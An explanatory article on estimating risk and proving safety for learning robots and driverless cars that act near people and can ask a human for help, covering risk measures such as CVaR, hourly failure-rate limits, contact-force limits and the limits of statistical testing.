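# Risk estimation and safety guarantees in sequential decisions with a human in the loop

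## What is the problem when a learning machine acts around people?

A machine makes sequential decisions when each action it takes changes the situation in which it must choose the next one. Robot arms, driverless cars and software agents work this way, and many of them learn how to act from data instead of following rules written by an engineer. With people nearby, a single wrong action can injure someone. Risk estimation is the task of estimating the chance of such an injury. Researchers who work on safety guarantees try to prove that this chance stays below some limit under certain assumptions. Many systems also keep a human in the loop, a person whom the machine can ask for a decision when it is unsure. Asking can lower the risk, but it takes that person's time and attention, and a machine that asks about everything saves very little work.

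### An arm at a shared workbench

A robot arm and a person may share a workbench, where they pass parts to each other, lift a board together or build a stack. Thumm, Trost and Althoff (2023) simulated such tasks in *Human-Robot Gym*, using human movements they recorded by motion capture. Their arm is a convenient example because every quantity in the simulation is exactly defined.

The *state* is everything about the arm and its surroundings at a given moment that affects what happens next, including the angle and speed of each joint, the position and opening of the gripper, and the positions of the objects and the person's body. An *action* is what the arm does next. Thumm and colleagues represent it as four numbers, three for how far the gripper should move in each direction and one for opening or closing it. An action lasts around 200 milliseconds, so the arm chooses about five times a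 second. The *policy* is the rule by which it chooses, and learning means adjusting that rule. The *horizon* is the number of steps, or the length of time, that we care about. It could be one handover, an eight-hour shift of about 144,000 actions, or the arm's whole working life.

Researchers usually describe this problem as a *Markov decision process*. Besides states and actions, it contains a transition function and a reward function. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state when the arm takes an action in a given state. The reward function scores each step, for example by giving a point when the part reaches its target. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The version that Thumm and colleagues use also specifies the set of starting states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count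 for less. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, averaged over all possible random outcomes.

The model requires the state to contain everything relevant, including what the worker intends to do next, which no sensor measures. In practice, the policy often receives even less than the sensors could supply. Thumm and colleagues found that training went better when the learner observed, for example, only the person's hands instead of the whole body. Expected return is also an odd objective near people, because it does not single out injury. Unless the designer adds a penalty or a separate constraint, a policy that strikes someone once in a hundred thousand handovers can outscore a slower policy that never does. For this reason, *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review of the field by Brunke, Greeff and colleagues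 (2021), separates the cost the robot minimises from the safety constraints it must respect while doing so.

### The people around the machine

*How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent*, a 2023 review of research on how robots can signal their next movement, sorts the people near a robot by how closely they are involved with it. They range from the collaborator, who works on the same task, to the bystander, who shares neither task nor goal with the robot but occupies part of its workspace. For questions of risk, it helps to sort people by what they stand to lose and what the machine can learn from them.

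A bystander, such as a colleague walking past the bench, can get hurt. She may have had no training with the machine, has no set rule for whether she or the machine moves first, and answers no questions, so any assumption about how she will move should be weak. A work partner stands within reach of the arm on purpose, and during a handover the partner and the arm have to touch the same object.

A *helper* answers the machine's queries, which may mean making a decision, demonstrating an action or taking over the controls. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give the examples of a doctor who oversees surgical robots and a backup driver in an autonomous car. The helper can also be far from any danger. Scholtz (2003), in *Theory and Evaluation of Human Robot Interactions*, reported that most people who dealt with mobile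 robots at the time operated them remotely, using a video picture and some means of steering. With queries, the machine instead acts alone and calls the operator when it needs help. Singi, He and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, see the benefit as freeing the operator from watching the whole task.

Some users are in all of these positions at once. When a robot helps someone dress, its arm moves against their body, and they may be the only person in the room who can answer its questions. This user bears both the risk and the interruptions, and can weigh one against the other. In other cases, the risk and the interruptions fall on different people. If a company halves the number of questions that reach its remote operators, it saves the operators time, but bystanders who had no part in the decision bear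 any added risk.

### Chance and ignorance

Two experiments by Singi and colleagues show that a machine can be unsure for different reasons. In both, a simulated agent crosses a grid towards a goal. The first grid is slippery, so the agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.45 and otherwise in a random direction. It sometimes slides into a trap even though it has trained on this map and observes its exact position. In the second experiment, the agent observes only the five-by-five patch of cells around it, and some places on the map look exactly alike. The same move can lead towards the goal from one of these places and into a wall from another. Here the agent is unsure because it doesn't know where it is, and a helper who sees the whole map can tell it.

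Researchers call uncertainty *aleatoric* when it comes from chance in the world and *epistemic* when it comes from the learner's ignorance. At the workbench, a slip of the worker's hand or noise in the camera image is a matter of chance. Other questions have an answer that the learner doesn't know, such as how heavy the part in the gripper is or whether this worker tends to reach across the arm for the screws. Brunke and colleagues count both kinds of uncertainty, along with imperfect models of how the robot moves, among the ordinary difficulties of robots near people.

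According to the usual rule, more data removes uncertainty due to ignorance, called epistemic uncertainty, but not uncertainty due to chance. Kendall and Gal's much-cited 2017 definition of epistemic uncertainty is "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a counterexample. Somebody has tossed a coin and hidden the result. The learner has to predict this result, which is the label at place 1, but all its training data come from place 0, where the labels are fresh coin tosses unrelated to the hidden one. After a million examples from place 0, the learner is still missing the one bit of information it lacked at the start, which a single observation at place 1 would supply.

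The problem at place 1 also arises at workbenches. Ten thousand recordings of other people may contain no information about whether a new colleague reaches across the arm, while asking her once can settle it. A similar problem arises when relevant data are scarce. Young shows that if only a small share η of the data comes from the place that matters, the number of examples needed grows as 1/η, so a habit that appears in one recording in 10,000 takes something like 10,000 recordings to learn much about. Whether data can reduce an uncertainty therefore depends on where the data come from. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) also finds the two-way split too crude, and proposes asking which part of the uncertainty is reducible given the decision at hand and how the training data arise.

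A strong reason to let a machine ask questions is that a query can bring in information that more of the same data never would. But the machine first has to detect that it lacks information. A common method is to train several neural networks and use their disagreement as a measure of the missing information, but Young proves that under some kinds of training the disagreement shrinks to zero even though the information is still missing.

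Risk that comes from chance is harder to remove by asking for help. This is hard to see in the slippery grid, because Singi and colleagues exempt the helper's moves from slipping, so a step the helper orders always goes where it should. On a real wet floor the helper's steps would slip too, and the best advice the helper could give would be to keep further away from the trap.

### What a guarantee consists of

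A safety guarantee for the arm means that, if assumptions A hold, the probability that harm event H occurs within horizon N is at most δ. Engineers can truthfully call two systems "provably safe" and mean very different things, because they have chosen A, H, N and δ differently.

The harm event is the easiest part to overlook. Thumm and colleagues place a checking layer between the policy and the motors. By default, this layer stops the arm before an imminent collision, so the event it excludes is a collision with a moving arm. That is too strict for a handover, where person and robot must come into contact, so the layer instead slows the arm to 5 millimetres per second before any contact. The excluded event is then contact at a higher speed. Thumm and colleagues consider contact at 5 millimetres per second painless, in line with the safety standard for industrial robots. That is plausible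 for a blunt gripper, but a gripper holding a blade can injure the worker even at low speed, so the harm event can't be defined by speed alone.

Brunke and colleagues distinguish three levels of strictness for the probability. At the highest level, the robot satisfies the constraint at every step (δ = 0). At the middle level, it satisfies the constraint with at least some probability p. At the lowest level, the designer only discourages violations or limits their expected total, which is one of several ways to measure risk over a run. A penalty in the cost function, for instance, discourages violations but does not by itself guarantee the worker any limit on them.

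A probability of injury is hard to interpret without a time horizon. Suppose that each action of the arm has a one-in-a-million chance of injuring the worker, independently of the others. At five actions a second, the chance of at least one injury is about 1.8 per cent over an hour and about 13 per cent over an eight-hour shift. Thumm and colleagues claim safety for an unlimited horizon because their layer lets the arm take its next small step only after verifying that the arm could still come to a safe stop afterwards. If the check fails, the arm carries out the last verified stop. The arm therefore always has a verified stop available, so the protection doesn't weaken over time.

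The proof does assume, though, that the arm begins in a safe stop. It also assumes that the layer receives the position and speed of the person's body parts, which a simulator can supply perfectly but a camera above a cluttered bench cannot. As *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) explains, a proof concerns a model of the robot, together with any data used in the design. The proven property carries over to the real robot in its real surroundings only if the assumptions hold there. If an assumption fails, the worker can no longer rely on the theorem, even though it is still true of the model.

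Li and colleagues found 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions in 104 papers on control, verification and runtime monitoring. Most often the guarantees concerned safety, and these often held only from certain starting conditions. The papers were frequently vague about their assumptions on sensing and perception, and rarely stated those about neural networks at all. The survey excluded research on human-machine interaction, so it cannot show how well that literature states its assumptions about human behaviour, which matter most at the workbench. For example, a guarantee based on recorded movements assumes that future workers will move like the people in the recordings. The simulated tasks use between 8 and 15 recordings each.

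### Low risk, useful work, few queries

A robot arm can satisfy a guarantee against harm without completing its task, for example by never leaving its resting position. In the 2023 experiments by Thumm and colleagues, the learners scored almost perfectly at picking up and placing objects, but none of the methods tested could solve the stacking task or take an object from a person's hand. The checking layer's guarantee applies whether or not the arm succeeds.

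In the "freezing robot problem", which Trautman and Krause described in 2010, a planner in complex enough surroundings rates every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes pointless detours. According to Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024), in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, the problem also affects factory robots that work with people and robots that help people dress. They argue that it starts well before a crowd is dense enough to block the way, and cite an experiment in which performance fell by a factor of three at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre. They attribute this to robots misjudging how much room people will make. Two people who meet at a doorway each shift a little and both get through, but a robot that expects the other to walk straight on stands aside unnecessarily. Sun and colleagues support this explanation with a single constructed doorway scene,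 so it is more a hypothesis than a finding. If they are right, some of the robot's caution does not make people safer, and a better model of people would let it do more work at the same risk.

An agent in a difficult situation can also ask for help. The agent of Singi and colleagues estimates how widely outcomes could vary from its present state, and calls the helper when the estimate reaches a threshold. It never calls if the threshold is very high, and calls at every step if the threshold is very low. Calling at every step works well, because Singi and colleagues assume the helper's advice is always good, but the agent is then no longer autonomous. Plaut and colleagues address the same concern by requiring that, over a horizon of T steps, both the learner's *regret* and its number of queries grow more slowly than T. Regret is how much less reward the learner collects than the helper would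 have collected from the same start. The average loss per step and the share of steps with a query then both shrink towards zero as T grows. They include a helper because some mistakes are irreparable (good driving afterwards cannot make up for a crash), and a learner without help or prior knowledge cannot safely find out which actions those are.

Low risk, useful work and few queries are conflicting aims, though any two are easy to achieve without the third. A robot arm that stands still is safe and makes no queries, but it does no work. An arm that asks before every movement can be safe and productive for as long as the helper keeps answering. An arm that neither stops nor asks gets a lot done, but its risk depends on its policy.

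All three aims came into conflict in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of the city and traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check before they proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. So many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and the resulting delays added to the congestion on already overloaded streets. Waymo eventually paused its service in the area and had the cars pull over and park, partly to keep them out of the way of emergency vehicles. Whether it is safe to stop and wait depends on the surroundings. A robot arm that does so is usually harmless, but a car at a junction can hold up an ambulance.

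This account comes from Waymo itself and includes no figures for the number of requests or the length of the delays. Waymo explains that it introduced the checks out of caution during its early deployment and is now adapting them to a larger fleet. Its cars will receive information about power cuts so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out more decisively, which should mean fewer requests and less waiting. Whether the risk stays as low depends on how often a check stopped a car from making a mistake, a figure Waymo's account does not include.

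## How is the risk of a long sequence of actions measured?

Suppose Waymo had published the missing figure, and the chance of a serious mistake was one in 100,000 each time a car crossed a dark junction without a confirmation check. If the 7,000 crossings that Saturday were independent, the chance of at least one serious mistake would be about 6.8 per cent. To judge a machine that acts repeatedly, we need a rule for adding up the risks of single steps, and we have to decide which feature of the total matters.

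### How small risks add up

If every step has the same chance p of a harm event, independently of the others, the chance of getting through T steps without one is (1 − p)^T, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^T. An arm with p = 0.0001 that takes 1,000 actions a day has about a 9.5 per cent chance of harming someone on a given day, and about a 95 per cent chance over thirty days.

The risks of different actions at a workbench are seldom independent. If someone knocks the camera out of position in the morning, every action that day becomes more dangerous. In an extreme case, the camera is so far out of position on one day in 10,000 that every action hits the worker, and on all other days no action does. Each action still has a risk of 0.0001, but the risk for the day is now also 0.0001, instead of the 9.5 per cent it would be if the risks were independent.

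By the *union bound*, the chance of at least one harm event is at most the sum of the chances at the single steps, p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T, however the steps depend on each other. For the arm's day this gives 10 per cent, close to the figure for independent steps. For thirty days it gives 300 per cent, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 100 per cent. The bound is most helpful for dividing a small risk budget among steps. To keep the total risk over 30,000 actions below 1 per cent, it is enough to keep the risk of each action below one in three million.

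When the risks at different steps are not independent, calculating the exact risk of the whole sequence requires conditional probabilities. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) write μ_t for the chance of avoiding an irreparable mistake at step t, given that none has happened before. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of avoiding one over all T steps is the product μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T. Suppose a robot arm has a 1 per cent chance of hitting a person's hand on its first reach. If the first reach is safe, the arm has detected where the hand rests, and the chance of a hit on the second reach is 0.5 per cent. The chance of completing both reaches safely is 0.99 × 0.995, or about 98.5 per cent.

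Plaut and colleagues use the product because a low average risk per step can still mean a high total risk. If a learner's risk per step is 1/√T over T steps, the average tends to zero as T grows. But at 10,000 steps it is still 1 per cent, and the learner is practically certain to make an irreparable mistake.

### Four measures of a whole run

A count of harm events gives a bruise and a crushed hand equal weight. To distinguish them, let Z be the total loss from a run, here the working days that people lose through injuries from one day of the arm's operation. In an invented example, a bruising policy bruises the worker's hand on one day in ten, and she misses one day of work each time. A crushing policy crushes her hand on one day in 1,000, and she misses 100 days each time. Under both policies, the average loss is 0.1 working days per day of operation.

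A *constrained Markov decision process* puts a limit on that average. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, write the problem as follows:

minimise E[Σ c(x_k, u_k)] subject to E[Σ d(x_k, u_k)] ≤ r₀

Here x_k and u_k are the state and action at step k, c is the cost of the task (time, for example), d is the safety cost and r₀ is the limit. Averages can be added over steps whether or not the steps are independent, which makes the problem convenient to solve. But with r₀ = 0.1 both policies are allowed, and the arm will use whichever finishes the work faster. Safety is harder to guarantee during learning. Plaut and colleagues point to two algorithms that stay within initially unknown limits. Both need a safe starting policy, periodic resets and a learner that can observe the safety costs.

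A *chance constraint* limits the probability that the total Z exceeds a threshold z: P(Z > z) ≤ δ. If z = 0 and δ is 1 per cent, the crushing policy passes with a probability of 0.1 per cent and the bruising policy fails with 10 per cent. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, consider chance constraints suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but not for outcomes that vary in severity. The crushing policy would still pass if each of its injuries led to 10,000 lost days.

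For a chance constraint over a whole run, counting violations at every step can also overstate the risk, because an arm that stays in a forbidden zone for ten steps is counted ten times for a single incident. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) solves this by adding a marker to the state that equals 1 only at the first violation. The marker's sum over the run is 1 if any violation occurs and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is exactly the probability of any violation, and the planner can treat it like an ordinary cost.

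The *worst case* is the highest cost that has any chance of occurring, however small. It is 1 day for the bruising policy and 100 for the crushing policy. Majumdar and Pavone remark that a car whose goal is never to crash would never leave the garage. A related requirement is the "anytime" constraint, which must hold at every step with probability one. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) reviews planning methods for this constraint that track the cost accumulated so far.

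*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, lies between the average and the worst case. It is the mean cost of the worst share α of outcomes. Its definition starts from *value at risk*, the smallest cost z that the run exceeds with probability at most α. CVaR also takes in how bad the costs beyond that point are:

CVaR_α(Z) = min over τ of { τ + E[max(Z − τ, 0)] / α }

The CVaR here is the average loss over the worst 1 per cent of days, or ten days in 1,000. Under the crushing policy, 100 days are lost on one of those ten days and none on the other nine, so the CVaR is 10. Under the bruising policy, one day is lost on each of the ten, so the CVaR is 1.

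| Measure of a day's cost | Bruising policy | Crushing policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of any injury | 10% | 0.1% |
| Worst case | 1 | 100 |
| CVaR, worst 1% of days | 1 | 10 |
| CVaR, worst 20% of days | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row shows how much the comparison depends on α. If the worst share is large enough to contain all the injuries of both policies, CVaR is the same for both. For a single yes-or-no harm event with probability p, CVaR is p/α, or 1 if p is larger than α, so it ranks policies below that cap in the same order as p does. CVaR becomes useful when injuries differ in severity.

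Sensitivity to rare, severe outcomes also makes CVaR hard to estimate. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, prove that an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities can change CVaR by any amount if it gives some probability to a high enough cost. Suppose the designer of the crushing policy has overlooked an accident that happens on one day in 10,000 and has a cost of 10,000 days. Including it raises the CVaR for the worst 1 per cent from 10 to about 110, while value at risk stays at zero. Shapiro and Li treat the stability of value at risk as a statistical advantage, but mention that others prefer CVaR because it responds to large losses. When people are nearby, the second view seems more convincing, since value at risk is stable here only because it leaves out the accident.

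### Majumdar and Pavone's axioms

Majumdar and Pavone ask which measures a robot could sensibly use at all. They imagine a certification agency that demands a deposit ρ(Z) before a robot may operate, large enough to satisfy the agency that the owner can cover the possible costs. They argue that any reasonable ρ should satisfy six axioms:

- Monotonicity: if Z is no higher than Z′ in every outcome, its risk is no higher either.
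- Translation invariance: a certain extra cost c raises the risk by exactly c.
- Positive homogeneity: if all costs double, the risk doubles, and likewise for any other factor.
- Subadditivity: ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′), so two robots together are at most as risky as the two taken separately.
- Comonotone additivity: if two costs always rise and fall together, their risks simply add up.
- Law invariance: costs with the same probability distribution have the same risk.

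The average, the worst case and CVaR satisfy all six axioms. Mean-variance, a popular measure that adds a multiple of the cost's variance to its expected value, does not. Majumdar and Pavone compare two controllers under four equally likely disturbances. The first costs 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the second costs 2, 2, 3 or 4, so the first is never worse and sometimes better. But the first controller's costs are more spread out, so its mean-variance is 3.75, compared with about 3.44 for the second. A robot that minimises this measure would therefore pick the more expensive controller. Majumdar and Pavone list law invariance as the only axiom that mean-variance satisfies. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, correctly adds translation invariance, since a fixed extra cost leaves the variance unchanged.

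In a sequence of decisions, a limit on variance can make a machine choose a higher cost than necessary. In an example by Chow and Pavone, a robot incurs a cost of either 0 or 10 in the first stage. It can then accept a further cost of 10 in both cases, for a total of 10 or 20 and a variance of 25. If the limit is below 25, the robot instead chooses a policy that adds 20 when the first cost was 0 and 10 when it was 10, so the total is always 20 and the variance is zero.

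Value at risk fails subadditivity. Suppose two arms each have an independent 4 per cent chance of an accident. Each meets a 5 per cent chance constraint, but the pair violates it because the chance of at least one accident is 7.84 per cent. The axioms also exclude entropic risk, a common measure in control theory, because it fails positive homogeneity, subadditivity and comonotone additivity. They exclude standard semi-deviation too, although it fails only comonotone additivity.

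The remaining measures are all weighted mixtures of CVaR at different levels of α. Each also equals the highest expected cost over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR at 5 per cent, that set contains every distribution in which no outcome is more than 20 times as likely as in the robot's model. This offers some protection if the model underestimates the probability of an accident, but none if it sets that probability to zero.

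The axioms apply less clearly to injuries. Majumdar and Pavone assume that costs are in money, and they justify subadditivity by the idea that one robot can make up for another's failure. A robot can do that by finishing another robot's assembly task, but its success doesn't make a worker's broken wrist any less severe. Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt whether subadditivity and comonotone additivity suit low-level control. Monotonicity is much harder to dispute, and it is enough to rule out mean-variance.

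### Why a plan's rating can change halfway

A robot can assess its plan at the start and again while carrying it out. If the two assessments can conflict even though nothing unforeseen has happened, the risk measure or the planning problem is not *time-consistent*. Chow and Pavone illustrate this with an example from Haviv. A person has a 10 per cent chance of winning a lottery and wants to keep the probability of bankruptcy below 0.3. After a win, squandering the money leads to certain bankruptcy, while saving it carries a risk of 0.05. After a loss, squandering carries a risk of 0.4 and saving a risk of 0.2. Squandering is more enjoyable in both cases.

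The best plan at the start is to squander after a win and save after a loss. Its risk is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, just within the limit. If the person then wins and applies the same limit again, the plan has a risk of 1 and is unacceptable. The plan was acceptable at the start because its dangerous branch was unlikely. An arm with a limit on its average risk over all days could similarly plan a very dangerous movement for a rare situation, and the safe days would not protect a worker in that situation.

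Chow and Pavone remove the contradiction by letting the limit change along the way. The planner keeps track of the remaining risk allowance and divides it among the possible next states, so that their combined risk stays within the current allowance. In the lottery, an allowance of 1 after a win and 0.2 after a loss satisfies the original limit. The plan is consistent, but only because the planner allows bankruptcy to be certain after a win. That may be acceptable for someone gambling with their own money. For a worker's safety, a limit that must hold along every possible course of events makes more sense. It also avoids the contradiction, but it rules out many plans that a limit on average risk would allow.

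CVaR can produce the opposite conflict, where a plan is unacceptable at the start but acceptable in every situation that can follow. Suppose CVaR is the mean of the worst two-thirds of outcomes, and a plan is acceptable if its CVaR is zero or less, where negative numbers are costs below the tolerated level. The plan can lead to two equally likely situations, each with three equally likely costs. These are 20, −20 and −20 in the first situation, and 1, −1 and −1 in the second. The worst two costs average zero in each situation, so the plan is acceptable in both. Seen from the start, the worst four of the six costs are 20, 1, −1 and −1, which average 4.75, so the plan is unacceptable. Majumdar and Pavone give a similar example and consider this kind of reversal irrational.

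Their remedy is to apply the measure afresh at every step, to the cost of the next step plus the risk already calculated for everything after it:

ρ(Z₁ + ρ(Z₂ + ρ(Z₃ + …)))

This nested form is time-consistent, but it can be far more cautious than CVaR of the total. Rigter shows the difference with a two-step process that has four equally likely endings. The worst two endings cost 2 and 4, so the CVaR of the total at α = 0.5 is their average, 3. Nested CVaR is 4, because taking the worse half of the transitions at each step leaves only the worst ending. With ten such steps, nested CVaR at α = 0.5 would be based on fewer than one run in a thousand, and over an arm's 1,000 daily actions it would hardly differ from the worst case.

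According to Shapiro and Li, the average and the worst case are the only measures that satisfy the first four axioms and law invariance and can also be broken down exactly step by step. A designer who wants something in between has to give up either consistency or a number that describes the total in a simple way. A robot can still minimise the CVaR of the total if it keeps a record of the run so far. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) builds on a method by Bäuerle and Ott that adds the running total to the state, so that the best next action can depend on how the run has gone.

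### From steps to hours

Machine-safety standards usually state risk as the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour (PFHD). Many applications in which robots and people work together aim for a certification level that requires a PFHD below 10⁻⁶. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of at least one in t hours is 1 − e^(−λt), which is about λt when λt is small. The table converts the 10⁻⁶ limit to other units for a robot arm that acts five times a second.

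| Unit | Number per hour | Risk at a PFHD of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Safety check every 4 milliseconds | 900,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹² |
| Action of 200 milliseconds | 18,000 | 5.6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Handover of 30 seconds | 120 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Eight-hour shift | 1/8 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Working year of 2,000 hours | 1/2,000 | 0.2% |

A thousand such arms would have about an 86 per cent chance of at least one dangerous failure within a working year. The arm with p = 0.0001 and 1,000 actions a day averages 0.0125 harm events an hour over an eight-hour day, which is 12,500 times the limit.

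The choice of unit can also affect which robot looks safer. If an arm works at half speed but its risk per handover stays the same, its risk per hour falls by half. A factory that needs 10,000 handovers is no safer with the slower arm, because the arm takes twice as many hours to complete them.

At 900,000 checks an hour, the limit leaves a risk of about 1.1 in a trillion for each check, far too little to measure by simply waiting for failures. Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, therefore split the probability in two. Their system predicts from camera images where a person could move, and checks every 4 milliseconds whether the arm could stop in time. A dangerous failure means that the person and the robot touch although the check found the movement safe, which can only happen if the prediction was wrong. This gives

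PFHD = N_h × P(F) × P(D | F)

where N_h is the number of checks per hour, F is a failed prediction and D is a dangerous failure. The calculation uses a value of 1.3 per cent for P(F). To estimate the other factor, Thumm and colleagues replayed failed predictions at 265 billion random placements around a simulated robot, and four of them led to a dangerous failure. After allowing for statistical error, they bound the PFHD at 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ with 99.999 per cent confidence.

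Multiplying by N_h does not require the checks to be independent, for the same reason that the union bound does not. If one wrong prediction lasts for a second, it can affect 250 checks in a row, and the sum counts each of them. The result may overstate the chance of an incident, which errs on the safe side.

The bound is more sensitive to how much time people spend near the arm. In the simulation, the person is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes per hour. If she stayed there for the whole hour and the risk grew in proportion, the bound would rise to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, well over the limit. Thumm and colleagues also stress that a low enough PFHD is necessary for certification but not sufficient.

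### How hard is the contact?

These probabilities have a clear meaning only once someone decides how hard a contact must be to count as harm. For robots that may touch people, the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 sets maximum forces and pressures for each region of the body. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of such limits, traces them to tests at the University of Mainz that measured the pressure at which 100 healthy adults began to feel pain at 29 places on the body. For brief impacts, the specification multiplies the limits by a factor, because tissue tolerates a short load better than a sustained one.

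A robot controls its speed more directly than the force of a collision, so engineers convert one into the other. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) explains the calculation, which treats the body part as a spring. If the maximum force is f and the stiffness is k, the spring can absorb an energy of

E = f² / (2k)

The specification then assumes that all the kinetic energy of the collision goes into the body part. With m_r and m_h for the effective masses of the robot and the body part, the combined mass is μ = 1/(1/m_r + 1/m_h), the energy at relative speed v is ½μv², and the highest permitted speed is

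v = f / √(μk)

In an invented example, the force limit is 100 newtons, the stiffness is 50,000 newtons per metre, and the two effective masses are 4 kilograms each. The body part can then absorb 0.1 joules, and the arm may approach at up to about 0.32 metres per second. If the limit for a brief impact is twice as high, the permitted energy quadruples and the permitted speed doubles.

With a limit like this, severity is reduced to whether a contact exceeds the limit, and a chance constraint or a PFHD can be applied to the contacts that do. Like all chance constraints, this ignores how far the limit is exceeded, so a contact slightly over it counts the same as one that breaks a bone. To account for the difference, a designer can assign a loss to each degree of injury and use CVaR. The limits are cautious in one respect, because pain usually begins before injury. But they are based on healthy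 adults, and a frail person may be injured by a force that those adults tolerated.

The shape of the tool also matters, because the same force produces ten times the pressure on a tenth of the area. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes a shield that limits contact energy according to the body part and the shape of the tool. It has separate limits for constrained contacts, in which the arm can trap a body part, and for unconstrained ones. In tests with blunt, wedge-shaped, edged and sheet-like tools, contact forces stayed within the chosen limits for the hand, lower arm, upper arm, chest and face. But the researchers had to derive the limits for sharp tools themselves, because no ISO standard then specified limits for sharp contacts.

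## How much can tests and past records prove about safety?

Once a force limit separates harmless contacts from harmful ones, a factory can count harm events. Suppose it runs a robot arm for 1,000 hours and counts none. The arm may be very safe, but an arm that hurts someone every 2,000 hours on average would still have a 61 per cent chance of running 1,000 hours without a harm event. To learn anything from a clean record, we have to work out which rates of harm it makes implausible.

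### The rule of three

If harm events occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in n hours is e^(−λn). The higher the rate, the more surprising a clean record becomes. By convention, statisticians reject every rate at which the record would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. The highest remaining rate satisfies

e^(−λn) = 0.05, which gives λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after n hours without a failure is about 3/n. For the arm above, 1,000 hours without a harm event, or half a working year, gives a bound of 0.003 per hour, or one harm event every 333 hours, which is a weak conclusion from that much testing.

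To show that an arm's PFHD is below 10⁻⁶, a manufacturer needs about 3 million failure-free hours. One arm running day and night would take 342 years. A fleet of 1,000 identical arms, each working 2,000 hours a year, would take a year and a half, if nobody changes the arms in that time. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

Many good machines would also fail this test. An arm with half the permitted failure rate has a 22 per cent chance of completing 3 million hours without a failure. Even an arm with a tenth of the permitted rate would fail the test about one time in four.

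A clean record is also weak evidence about any period much longer than itself. If we considered all failure rates equally likely before the test, the chance of another t clean hours after n clean hours is n/(n + t). The arm with 1,000 clean hours therefore has a 50 per cent chance of another 1,000, and a 10 per cent chance of another 9,000. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that engineers can justify only fairly modest reliability claims scientifically. Stronger claims need other evidence, such as knowledge of how the machine works.

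### Two attempts to avoid the waiting

Engineers faced this problem long before robots learned from data. Regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner's control system to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a test would need 3 billion failure-free hours to show this, or about 34 years with 10,000 copies of the system running in parallel. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) examined two ways to avoid this much testing and found that neither works.

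A reliability growth model extrapolates the trend in the time between failures, which gets longer as programmers fix each fault that appears. Butler and Finelli found that using these models to support a claim about very rare failures still takes far too much testing.

The second approach is to have separate teams write versions of the same program that check each other. Suppose two versions of an arm's collision check each fail in one hour out of 100,000. If the failures are independent, both versions fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if both teams misread the same sentence of the specification, one failure in 1,000 might affect both versions. They would then fail together once in 100 million hours, 100 times as often. Testing can't rule out such a weak connection, because that would take about 300 million hours of failure-free operation. Butler and Finelli therefore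 object to assuming independence.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same arithmetic to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive ln(20)/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death. That would take 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

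Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. An estimate accurate to within 20 per cent needs about 96 deaths. At the death rate for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or four centuries for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone cannot demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

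### A learner does not stay the same

The rule of three assumes that λ stays constant for the whole test, but λ can change when a learner updates its policy. Suppose 1,000 arms work 40 hours a week and receive a new policy every Monday, trained on the previous week's data. Each policy then runs for 40,000 arm-hours. A week without a failure gives an upper bound on λ of 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, 75 times the limit.

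If the manufacturer adds up the hours from all the weeks, it assumes that no update made the policy more dangerous, which is what a safety test is supposed to check. Even when the average policy improves, a single update can introduce a new fault, such as a shortcut that takes the arm past the worker's elbow.

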